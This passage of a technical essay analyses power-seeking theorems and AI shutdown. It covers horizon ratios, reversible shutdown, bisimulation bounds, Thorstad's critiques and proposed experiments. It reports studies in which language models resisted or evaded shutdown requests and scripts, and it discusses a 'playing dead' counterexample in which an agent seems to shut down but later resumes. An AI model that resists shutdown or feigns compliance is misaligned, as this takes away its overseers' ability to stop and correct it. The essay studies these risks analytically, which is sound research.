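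Such an argument exists for a slightly random ghost as long as games are short. Suppose that every game ends within k moves and that in each move the ghosts deviate from their predictable behaviour with probability at most ε. The chance of any deviation during the game is then at most kε. Nothing changes after the game ends, so each policy's RSD shifts by at most 2kε and its average reward by at most kε. With 100 moves and ε = 0.0001, the average reward shifts by at most 0.01. If the randomness doesn't affect the result of immediate death, the agent's preference changes for at most 1% of uniformly drawn reward functions, even if the agent is perfectly patient.

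The result is different if the game-over state starts a new game with probability ε at each step and Pac-Man can avoid getting into the same dangerous situation again. Moving left then leads to a long wait but doesn't rule out any permanent outcome, so both moves are average-optimal for every reward function, as with the reversible shutdown.

In the three-outcome environment, making shutdown reversible hardly changes the RSDs available from the start, so a smoothness argument applied to them correctly predicts the agent's long-run behaviour. But the first move depends on the set of RSDs available after entering ∅, which grows abruptly. When chance mixes A and B and the agent cannot return, even the RSDs available from the start change abruptly.

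Just below γ = 1, the probability that an action is optimal is continuous but can be extremely sensitive. With a reversible shutdown and ρ = 100, the two first moves are so close in normalised value that a cost of 0.01 per step makes resistance suboptimal for every reward function (see the earlier table of costs). Any Lipschitz constant for Turner's argument must therefore depend on the distance between the competing actions' visit distributions.

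### Two different problems

Ofer's objection is about what the theorems prove. A random ghost can remove the exact copy they require, and if it does, Corollary 6.14 can't establish that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death. This holds even if game over is permanent, and it holds at γ = 1 however mild the randomness is. Most reward functions can still favour survival, as the calculation with 100 screens shows.

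On that separate question, Turner's reply gives good reason to expect that a strong tendency will survive small irregularities, but it doesn't restore the proof. For large irregularities, one has to calculate how much control the agent keeps. The reply also doesn't determine a perfectly patient agent's first move when game over is occasionally reversed, because that case violates its assumption that the available visit distributions change only a little.

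If a maze has both a random ghost and an automatic restart, the ghost is part of the baseline game and the restart is the added noise. In the baseline game, the share of reward functions that favour survival depends on Pac-Man's control over the ending. The 4ρ bound limits the restart's effect as long as the agent's horizon is short. For example, if a restart happens every 10,000 steps on average and the agent's effective horizon is 100 steps, the restart can change the first move for at most 4% of uniformly drawn reward functions.

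## Small changes to an environment where the agent accepts shutdown

In the cases so far, an agent tends to avoid shutdown, and noise may weaken that tendency. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) instead starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment and examines whether it still accepts shutdown in a slightly different one. Developers face this question whenever they test an agent in one setting and deploy it in another.

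Earlier work looked at large changes. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, and that this becomes more likely as its discount factor rises. They assumed that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it met in training.

### Shutdown and distance

Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. The modeller chooses the set, which could, for example, contain only states where the agent has shut down within five minutes of deployment. For a number of steps N and a margin η, the environment is safe at (N, η) if every policy whose total discounted reward from every state is within η of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average.

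To compare environments, they use a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave when the agent takes the same actions in both. The distance between states s and s' satisfies

d(s, s') = max over a of [c_R |R(s,a) − R(s',a)| + c_T W(P(s,a), P(s',a))].

R is the reward and P(s,a) is the distribution over next states. W measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance it moves. The distance between two states therefore depends on the distances between the states that can follow them. The constants c_R and c_T add up to 1, and c_T must be at least γ. Gunter and colleagues set c_T = γ and c_R = 1−γ in their main example, and the calculations below use the same values. With these values, two states that give rewards of 0.3 and 0.5 per step forever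 are 0.2 apart.

The same formula gives the distance between states from different environments. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either environment to the closest state in the other. The environments can have different numbers of states.

### The theorem for near-optimal policies

Suppose an environment is safe at (N, η). Gunter and colleagues prove that, for some distance D > 0, any environment less than D away from it is safe at (N+1, η/2), provided that the new environment's safe states are more than √D away from all its other states. The extra step and the halved margin are only for convenience, since a small enough D makes both changes as small as one likes.

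The proof first merges states at distance zero from each other. If D is small compared with the distances between the remaining states, each state of the new environment corresponds to exactly one of them. The probability of moving between any two matched states then changes by at most √D. The expected stopping time is a sum of powers of the transition matrix among the states that are not safe. Where this sum is finite, a small enough change in the matrix adds at most one step to the expected stopping time.

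The theorem needs the isolation condition because a state can closely resemble a safe state without being one. It also assumes that safe states remain inescapable in the new environment, so it does not cover a shutdown that an operator occasionally reverses, unless one models the reversible shutdown as a separate state that is not safe.

### Playing dead

In a counterexample by Gunter and colleagues, the shutdown state ∅ gives no reward and is the only safe state. They add a "playing dead" state and redirect to it every transition that used to lead to ∅. In the new state, one action gives a reward of ε per step and returns the agent to a running state with probability ε. All other actions give nothing and leave the agent where it is. They prove that the new environment can be as close as one likes to the old one, even though no nearly optimal policy in the new environment ever reaches ∅.

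Suppose a job takes ten steps, gives a reward of 1 at the end and leads to shutdown whatever the agent does. The playing-dead state returns the agent to the start of the job with probability one in a million per step, and γ is 0.999. An optimal agent repeatedly does the job and then waits a million steps on average. Its expected time to reach ∅ has risen from ten steps to infinity, but it is inactive 99.999% of the time.

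The stopping time is unbounded because every route to ∅ in the changed environment now ends in the playing-dead state, so no policy can reach ∅, whatever the agent prefers. This is already true at ε = 0, when the new state is an exact copy of ∅ at distance zero, because the metric compares rewards and transitions but not which states are labelled "safe". At ε = 0, adding the copy to the safe set would repair the example. This doesn't work for any positive ε, because the agent can then leave the playing-dead state, and a safe state must be inescapable.

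With a positive ε, the copy is no longer a recurrent class on its own but forms one with the ten states of the job under the optimal policy. There are still two recurrent classes, counting the unreachable ∅, so the disturbance is regular by Schweitzer's criterion. The long-run share of time in the playing-dead state therefore goes to 1 as ε goes to 0. In the reversible shutdown discussed earlier, by contrast, an agent that prefers running stays in a running state once someone has switched it back on.

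Staying in the playing-dead state forever is also nearly as good as leaving it, though the counterexample doesn't depend on this. With γ = 0.999, leaving adds only about 0.002 units of reward, so a policy that stays forever is within η of the optimum for any η above that amount. Some nearly optimal agents therefore never run again, although the theorem counts them as never shutting down. As with the reversible shutdown, this difference grows with the agent's patience. With an effective horizon of a billion steps, leaving adds about 2,000 units.

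Gunter and colleagues describe the example as deceptive behaviour, because the agent at first follows the same path as before and resumes activity much later. But the agent doesn't choose to play dead, because the environment offers it no other way to stop. A stronger example would let the agent choose between ∅ and the playing-dead state. In the ten-step job example, an exactly optimal agent would choose the playing-dead state, but for margins above 0.002 some nearly optimal agents would choose ∅.

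### The distance in the two limits

In their proof, Gunter and colleagues show that the playing-dead state is at most ε/(1−γ+γε) away from ∅. In terms of the horizon ratio, this is

ρ/(1+γρ).

The distance equals this bound if some action at the restart state keeps the agent running and gives a reward that differs from that of ∅ by 1 per step forever. That action can earn less than ∅, so the original environment can still be safe at (N, η). The bound goes to 0 in the noise-first order and to 1 in the patience-first order. Gunter and colleagues assume that ε is below (1−γ)η divided by ten times the number of states. This keeps ρ below η/10, so for small η the horizon is short compared with the escape time.

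The counterexample uses a discounted distance but an undiscounted definition of safety. An agent with a short horizon hardly distinguishes the playing-dead state from ∅, but the expected stopping time also depends on events far beyond that horizon.

If all runs are short, the distance can be small even for very patient agents. In the example with the ten-step job, the distance is about 0.000002 at every horizon much longer than the job, because the agent earns only about two units of reward per million steps. The limiting distance is then 0 whichever limit is taken first, as expected for a regular disturbance.

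An undiscounted distance can instead jump from 0 to 1 under an arbitrarily small change. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies such a distance between states that carry labels, such as "off" and "running". The distance is the probability that two copies of the system, one started in each state, ever show different labels when run together in the way that keeps them most alike. One example compares a state that never changes with one that has probability ε per step of moving to a differently labelled state. Their distance is 0 at ε = 0 and 1 for every positive ε. If one multiplies later differences by γ for each step of delay, the distance becomes γρ/(1+γρ), which is nearly the bound above when γ is close to 1.

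| Horizon ratio ρ | Discounted distance (γ close to 1) | Undiscounted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1 |

The undiscounted distance also detects the playing-dead state when the job lasts only ten steps, because the agent eventually runs again. However, it can be too sensitive. Fatmi and colleagues show that a fair coin and a very slightly biased one are at distance 1 if both are tossed forever.

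Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, give an exact test for such jumps. The distance between two equivalent states stays small under all sufficiently small changes exactly when two copies of the chain, one started from each state, can be run together so that they reach the same state with probability 1. The state ∅ and an exact copy of it fail this test because each stays where it is, so they never meet. The paper also covers states that are not equivalent, and its algorithm decides every case in polynomial time. The test applies to Markov chains, and therefore to an agent with a fixed policy. An engineer could use it to find states that look like shutdown but might not be permanent if the estimated transition probabilities are slightly wrong.

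### How small the change must be

Gunter and colleagues prove that a permitted distance D exists and warn that it may be extremely small. They give no formula for D, so their theorem doesn't establish how it depends on the stopping time. However, one can work out this dependence for changes in transition probabilities under a fixed policy.

Let N be the largest expected stopping time from any state. Without the change, each step reduces the expected remaining time by exactly one. Suppose that the change alters the transition probabilities among the running states by at most κ in total from each state. It can then add back at most κN per step. If κN is below 1, the agent still makes progress, and its stopping time is at most

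N/(1−κN).

An agent that shuts down with probability 1/N at each step reaches this bound exactly if the change lowers that probability by κ.

| Stopping time N | Largest κ that adds at most one step | Largest κ that at most doubles the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.000099 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0005 |

The change must be smaller than 1/N to guarantee a finite stopping time in every environment of this kind. It must be smaller than 1/(N(N+1)), roughly the inverse square of the stopping time, to guarantee a stopping time of N+1.

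Greater patience further restricts D in the metric of Gunter and colleagues. Suppose a running state gives a reward of 1 per step and leads to ∅ with probability 1/N per step, whatever the agent does. Its distance from ∅ is about N/(N+H), where H is the effective horizon. The isolation condition requires this distance to exceed √D, even if the environment doesn't change. For N = 100, D must be below 0.0083 at a horizon of 1,000 steps and below about 0.00000001 at a million steps. In such an environment, the theorem holds for each γ below 1 if D is small enough, but no single D works for every γ.

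### Fixed policies and language models

The second setting needs neither a reward function nor a discount factor. The agent, such as a language model, has a fixed policy that varies smoothly with its input. Each state consists of an embedding (the vector that represents the input inside the model) and facts about the world that the model can't observe. Actions are the tokens the model may emit. Safety is now the probability that the agent ever reaches a safe state from a given distribution of starting states.

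The size of a change has two parts. One is the change in transition probabilities, summed over all states and actions. The other is how far the embeddings move, multiplied by half the number of states and by b, a bound on how quickly the policy's output changes with its input. The embeddings would move only slightly if the deployment inputs resembled the test inputs.

Gunter and colleagues prove that small changes to the environment can raise the probability of shutdown abruptly but lower it only gradually. If an agent that would otherwise run forever gets a tiny chance of shutdown at each step, the probability can rise from 0 to 1 because a recurrent class of running states disappears. The probability can't fall abruptly, because existing routes to shutdown remain almost as likely as before.

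For small enough changes to the environment, the probability of shutdown falls by less than τ(1+τ) times the number of safe states for each unit of change. Here τ = 1/(1−λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. In simple cases, τ is the expected stopping time.

To check how tight this is, suppose that an agent with one running state shuts down with probability 1/T per step. The change adds a probability ε per step of falling into a trap from which it can never shut down. The probability of shutdown falls from 1 to

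1/(1+εT).

This is the formula for the one-way leak, with the stopping time T in place of the discounted horizon. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the probability falls by 0.0099. The published rate allows a fall of up to 2.02, which is no restriction because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

The overlap argument of Lobel and Parr gives a simpler bound for any fixed policy. If δ is again the largest change in any row of the transition matrix, the probability of shutdown falls by at most δ/2 for each step that the unchanged agent is expected to run, or δT/2 in total. In the example, δ is 2ε and the bound is 0.01. A change is therefore harmless if δ is small compared with 1/T, but the trap shows that a larger change can do serious harm. The published bound, which grows with the square of τ, supports only the first conclusion, and only for smaller changes.

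### What remains unproved

Both definitions of safety allow an agent to resist at first, as long as it shuts down later. Gunter and colleagues point out that a small chance of shutdown at every step would make any agent safe by the first definition, although nobody would regard that as a solution. They also expect their second result to become harder to use as models improve, because a more capable model distinguishes tests from deployment more easily, so its embeddings of the two are further apart. They leave open whether real models that meet the theorems' conditions are robust to changes too large for the bounds to cover.

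An agent's shutdown behaviour can vary considerably between settings. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions and tested seven language models, which could check whether a request came from a trusted operator. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of cases on software-repair tasks and in 11.7% on command-line tasks. Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23.0% in a simpler set-up where it couldn't verify requests.

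The wording of a request can matter as much. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the three most capable models evaded a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. When other researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. The theorem is consistent with these results because it allows large changes in behaviour if b is large or the embeddings move far. To apply it to such a model, one would have to measure b, how far the embeddings move, and how long the agent usually runs before it stops.

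## AI agents trained in episodes and deployed for long periods

The horizon ratio ρ compares how far ahead an agent's rewards matter with an escape time. For a language-model agent, the horizon could come from the discount factor or maximum episode length in training, or from the number of actions a deployed task takes. It could also come from the agent's learned goals, if it has any, which may concern the current task or next year's profits. Each outcome has its own escape time. An operator may restart a switched-off agent within a day, while a deleted model may stay deleted permanently.

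Engineers can read the training settings from a configuration file and the task length from a log, but they can't learn from either what period the agent's goals cover. The choice between the two orders of limits depends mainly on how that period compares with the escape time.

### Discount factors and episode lengths in training

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that developers who apply reinforcement learning to language models commonly set the discount factor γ to 1, because episodes have finite length. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), an earlier survey, gives the example of Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers used γ = 1.

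No reward arrives after an episode ends, so the episode length acts as the horizon even when the discount factor is 1. Setting the discount factor to 1 is therefore not equivalent to taking the patience-first limit.

Some training recipes discount future rewards. *BLPO* (2026) uses γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps, and trains on household tasks of up to 50 steps and shopping tasks of up to 30. At the first step, a reward that arrives at the fiftieth is discounted to about 8% of its value. Other recipes allow longer episodes. *VSearcher* (2026) stops a run after 30 tool calls or two and a half hours, and *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents over more than 75 rounds of tool use. *KLong* (2026) raises the time limit in stages because its tasks can take more than 12 hours, which is too long for training on complete runs.

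The definition of a step also varies. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recipes in which an action is a single token, a whole response or an entire interaction. Treating the entire interaction as one action fixes γ at 1 and removes any incentive to finish quickly. The horizon ratio is the same in tokens, responses or minutes, as long as the horizon and the escape time are measured in the same unit.

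### A horizon with a fixed end

For episodes of H steps without discounting, the two-state chain needs a slightly different formula. The probability of being in the starting state at step t is still 1/2 + (1/2)(1−2ε)^t. Averaging over steps 0 to H−1 and summing the geometric series gives

share = 1/2 + (1−(1−2ε)^H)/(4εH).

When ε is small, the share depends almost entirely on εH, the episode length divided by the escape time. The table compares this share with the discounted share at the same ratio.

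| Horizon divided by escape time | Fixed episode | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.716 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.502 |

In a short episode, noise has about half the effect it has under discounting with the same nominal horizon, because the average step comes H/2 steps after the start, while the average delay under discounting is about one full effective horizon. As before, the order of the limits matters. The share goes to 1/2 if H goes to infinity first, and to 1 if ε goes to 0 first.

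A fixed end also makes the incentive to avoid shutdown depend on the time remaining. With h steps left, an agent in the reversible shutdown state expects to spend (1−(1−ε)^h)/ε of those steps there. If the agent earns 0.5 more reward per step while running and ε = 0.0001, shutdown reduces its expected reward by about 3,160 with 10,000 steps left, but by only about 50 with 100 steps left. For a discounting agent, the loss from shutdown is the same at every step.

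### What follows a reset

Training continues after an episode ends. Huang's *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2020) distinguishes the decision environment, which ends with the task, from the learning environment, which is an endless loop of episodes. The analysis requires that every episode begin in the same way, whatever the agent did before, and that the average episode length be finite under every policy.

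Under these conditions, every policy has exactly one steady state. Because all episodes start alike, any state the policy can reach can occur in the next episode, so the agent can get from any such state to any other within two episodes. If a fraction α of episodes visits a state, the average time between visits is at most the mean episode length divided by α, which is finite. By a standard theorem about Markov chains, these two facts imply a unique long-run distribution.

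In the learning environment, A, B and ∅ are never separate recurrent classes under a single policy. Even if a policy always enters shutdown, the next reset takes the agent out of it. One might conclude that a trained agent treats every shutdown as temporary, as in the patience-first order.

But this depends on whether rewards after the reset count. Huang recovers the usual training objective with a discount factor that is 1 within an episode and 0 at terminal states, so later episodes add nothing to the value of a choice in the current one. Huang also proves that the expected reward per episode equals the average reward per step multiplied by the mean episode length. The two objectives can therefore rank policies differently if their mean episode lengths differ. A policy that earns 10 per 100-step episode is better per episode than one that earns 6 per 20-step episode, but earns only a third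 as much per step.

Suppose that shutdown ends the episode, and that an agent earning 1 per step is shut down halfway through a 100-step episode. The agent loses 50 in episode reward, but its average reward over the loop of episodes does not change, because a new episode starts at once.

Depending on the training software, an interruption may not end the episode. In *QwenGyre* (2026), a framework for training on very long tasks, one execution covers a whole task, including retries. If a crash leads to a retry, the agent can still earn its reward afterwards, so the crash works like a reversible shutdown within the episode. *VSearcher* instead excludes runs that time out or hit errors from the training loss and uses them only when comparing runs with each other, so its agent gets little direct feedback about interruptions of any kind.

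Huang's analysis adds a small chance of a one-step pause at the start of each episode so that the state distribution converges over time. The pause leaves the relative shares of all other states unchanged, as expected of a regular disturbance. In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, the distribution fluctuated indefinitely without pauses, while a stronger version of the method brought it close to its steady state within about three average episode lengths. A disturbance can therefore have a large effect on training even if it hardly affects the choice between outcomes.

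### Why training need not fix the period of the goals

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) caution in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a reward function need not describe a trained agent's goals. Reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly distinguishes the function that training optimises from any function that the agent learns to optimise internally, and notes that researchers disagree about whether agents will learn such a function.

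Suppose an agent trains on programming sessions of at most 50 steps and gets a reward if its code passes the tests at the end. It could learn the goal of passing the tests by the end of the session, or the goal of producing software that keeps working for a year. If no training session forces a choice between them, both goals lead to the same actions and reward. After deployment, an agent with the longer-term goal might give up some progress in one session to prevent a shutdown in the next, while an agent with the shorter-term goal would have no reason to.

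The discount factor used in training affects behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the hidden number was larger or smaller. At lower discount factors the model used fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that binary search needs. This is good evidence that discounting changes how quickly an agent finishes the kind of task it trained on. But the game ends when the model finds the number or runs out of turns, so the experiment can't test whether the model gives any weight to what happens afterwards.

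### Deployed tasks and METR's time horizon

AI agents are being deployed on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its system, under human direction, performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), expected tasks of several weeks to become possible in 2027 if the trend holds.

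METR's time horizon measures a model's ability. A model with a 16-hour time horizon could give no weight to anything beyond the next minute, as long as each minute's work moved the task forward. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long the model is exposed to interruptions, since a task that takes a person 16 hours may take the model far less or far more time.

If anything, METR's measure resembles an escape time. Suppose a model goes irrecoverably wrong at a constant rate per hour of human work. If it succeeds at 50% of 16-hour tasks, it stays on course for an average of about 23 hours (16 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The real failure rate may well vary over a task, but even in this simple model, the time horizon belongs on the side of the ratio that describes the environment and the agent's errors. It does not measure how the agent values delayed reward.

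### Two hypothetical agents

A programming agent might take 10,000 actions per task, with a one-in-a-million chance of interruption during each action. If its goal ends with the task, the horizon ratio is 0.01, and it finishes without interruption 99% of the time.

Under discounting, noise could reverse the choice between working and permanent shutdown for at most a fraction 4ρ of uniformly drawn reward functions. A fixed end halves this bound because the average action comes only half a horizon after the start, so the bound for this agent is 2%. The noise-first order describes this agent well. If the same agent had learned a goal that covers 100 million actions, its ratio would be 100, even with the same training and tasks.

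The other agent has an effective horizon of 30 days, and its operators reverse a shutdown after one day on average, so its ratio is 30. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1 per day and the agent earns 0.5 per day more when running than when off. It would lose 15 units of reward from a permanent shutdown and 0.5 × 30/31, or about 0.48, from the reversible one.

The POWER gap between running and shutdown is only 0.008, compared with 0.25 for a permanent shutdown, so in this respect the patience-first order is a good approximation. But the agent would sacrifice up to about half a day's maximum reward to avoid the shutdown.

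When a job has a deadline, even this agent can lose much of the job's reward because of a short shutdown. Suppose the job needs one more day of work and is due in two days. If the restart is equally likely at every moment and takes a day to come on average, the chance that it comes within a day is 63%. Shutdown then reduces the agent's expected reward from the job by 37%, although its goals extend for a month.

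### Arguments for each order

The noise-first order suits agents whose goals end with the task. Tasks usually finish long before a hardware failure or a rare restart occurs, in which case the bounds above limit the error. But this argument assumes that the goals end when the task does, which training can't guarantee, and that every route out of an outcome has been found.

The patience-first order is easier to justify for agents that care about a lasting state of affairs. Operators update models, restore backups and restart servers, so few operational states are permanent over a long enough period. Modelling them as permanent would exaggerate how much an agent loses from a single shutdown. However, the limit assumes that the same probabilities apply for many escape times. If an agent's shutdowns last a year on average, its operators, rules and hardware would have to stay the same for decades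 before the limit described it, and someone would probably have replaced the agent by then.

Economists faced the same problem in evolutionary game theory in the 1990s. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob let players occasionally switch strategy at random and asked where a population spends nearly all its time as these switches become rare. They let time go to infinity before the noise goes to zero, which corresponds to the patience-first order.

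The wait can be very long. Suppose that ten players each make a mistake with probability 1% per round. The group moves from convention B to convention A if at least four make mistakes in the same round, and moves back if at least seven do. In the long run the group spends almost all its time at A. But the chance of leaving B is about two in a million per round, so a group that starts at B has a 98% chance of still being there after 10,000 rounds.

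In *Musical Chairs* (1995), Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan distinguished the "long run", the time a population needs to reach the first equilibrium near which it lingers, from the "ultralong run", which is long enough for the limiting distribution to describe the population's behaviour. Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that the wait depends heavily on who plays whom. If people interact only with their neighbours, a convention can spread from a small group, and even a large population may change quickly. Economists thus had good reasons to use either prediction, depending on the waiting time in each case.

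For an AI agent, one can often avoid the choice by using the actual ratio between the horizon and the escape time. Both are finite, and the formulas for the two-state chain and the three-outcome environment work at any ratio. This seems the best default, but it has drawbacks. A real system has several escape times, and someone has to estimate each of them as well as the period the agent's goals cover. There is also no general theorem for counting reward functions at an arbitrary ratio.

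Being uncertain about the ratio is different from knowing that it is intermediate. Suppose that shutdowns last a day on average and that the agent's effective horizon is equally likely to be one hour or 30 days. The POWER gap is 0.24 if the horizon is one hour and 0.008 if it is 30 days. The average, 0.124, is the gap for a horizon of about one day, which we know this agent doesn't have.

### What counts as a state

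Any count of outcomes also depends on whether the modeller is free to choose the decision process or the agent's architecture determines it. A modeller could describe "game over" as one state or as a million, which would change the count. But once engineers have decided what the agent observes and which actions it can take, the transition probabilities are facts about the world, so one can check whether the game-over screen comes in a million versions.

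The reply is convincing for Pac-Man, but language-model agents are a harder case. In the formulation Yang and colleagues describe, a state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and each action adds a token. Transitions are deterministic, so ε is 0, and no state recurs. In an endless tree where every state has the same number of continuations, all states have the same POWER if their rewards are independent draws from one distribution. Nothing in such a model can reduce the agent's options, because the model leaves out the computer that an operator might switch off.

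A model of shutdown has to include the computer the agent runs on, but the agent's architecture doesn't determine how much else to include. Leaving out hardware failures is reasonable for a training run of a few days, but it could be a serious mistake for an agent that runs for ten years. If the agent's state includes a log of every restart, a restart never returns it to exactly the state it was in before the shutdown. Whether the restart undoes the shutdown then depends on whether the agent's goals depend on the log.

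The same question matters for Thorstad's "Dreamland" example. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. The propositions of Turner and colleagues then imply that most reward functions favour entering the network. With 98 such states and two running states, all with independent rewards, the network contains the best state for 98% of reward functions. If the 98 states share a single reward, the figure is one third.

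Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, including its behaviour around ordinary shutdown. If it would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. The first possibility seems much more plausible, and it means that predicting behaviour requires evidence about which differences matter to the agent. We can learn from the architecture which states an agent can tell apart, but the agent may not care which of those states it is in.

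Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. An agent with a fixed reward function acts on that function, regardless of what it would do under permuted rewards. So "most" has to describe what designers or training might have produced. But designers don't pick rewards by shuffling them among states, and according to Thorstad, the claim that their choices would go badly wrong needs a separate argument. The theorems also don't address whether an agent that avoids shutdown would take power from humanity.

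These objections apply whichever limit is taken first. Even if we knew the horizon ratio exactly, we would not know how likely each reward function is. A realistic distribution of reward functions would still give different answers at ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 30.

### Theorems that need no patience

Turner and Tadepalli prove results that don't involve optimal policies or a discount factor. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of its parameters reverses every preference for the first set. The parameters need not be rewards. For any retargetable procedure, at least half of the permutations of each parameter setting make the procedure favour the second set, excluding ties. If n suitable permutations always lead to distinct settings, at least n times as many permutations make the procedure favour the second set as make it favour the first.

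"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge as its main example. The player has to leave a first room to explore a temple. The agent plays for 1,000 steps, and its reward depends only on the last screen. Far more screens are reachable outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions lead the agent to leave. A learning algorithm must also be able to find the way out. According to the paper, DQN, a well-known early algorithm, never leaves the room under any of the reward functions considered, so changing its reward can't make it leave.

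These results remove the patience limit, but an escape time can still matter. For random environments, Turner and Tadepalli remark that the agent would choose among distributions over final screens and the analysis would be similar. This can go wrong in the environment where the agent chooses A, B or ∅ once and noise then moves it between A and B. Suppose only the state at step T counts and the rewards are again 0, 0.6 and 1.

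As before, noise changes the choice only when the 0.6 is at ∅. The value of running is then the probability that the agent is in its chosen state at step T. This probability drops below 0.6 once T exceeds about 0.8 escape times. After that, shutdown is the better option for most placements, so the procedure that picks the best option is no longer retargetable from shutdown to running. With ε = 0.001, a rollout of 1,000 steps is long enough for this to happen.

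Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a decision procedure has a tendency in the limit of infinite running time, it usually has it after some finite time. Their example is value iteration, an algorithm that plans one step further ahead with each round. In the same environment, with total reward and the placements of 0, 0.6 and 1, value iteration does eventually favour shutdown for most placements, as it does in the limit. By the formula for fixed episodes, this takes about 2.5 escape times. If ε is one in a million, that is 2.5 million rounds, and an algorithm that stops after 10,000 has the opposite tendency.

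### An experiment that would separate the two time scales

None of the training studies cited here varies the agent's horizon and the length of a shutdown separately. Liu and colleagues vary only the discount factor. A small experiment in the three-outcome environment could vary them separately. The table lists the predictions when running gives 0.5 more reward per step than shutdown. The POWER gap is again an average over uniform rewards.

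| Effective horizon (steps) | Average shutdown (steps) | Horizon ratio ρ | Reward lost to shutdown | POWER gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 45 | 0.227 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 45 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 250 | 0.125 |

The two middle rows have the same loss, but their POWER gaps differ by a factor of ten. If an optimal agent had to give up 35 units of reward to resist shutdown, it would accept shutdown in the top row and resist in the other three.

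Experimenters could also learn about the agent's goals by training it with one shutdown length, telling it that the length has changed, and observing its choices without further training. An agent whose goals end with the episode should ignore any part of a shutdown that comes after the episode. If the agent gives up more to avoid a shutdown that lasts far beyond the episode than to avoid one that ends with it, its goals probably extend beyond the episodes it was trained in.
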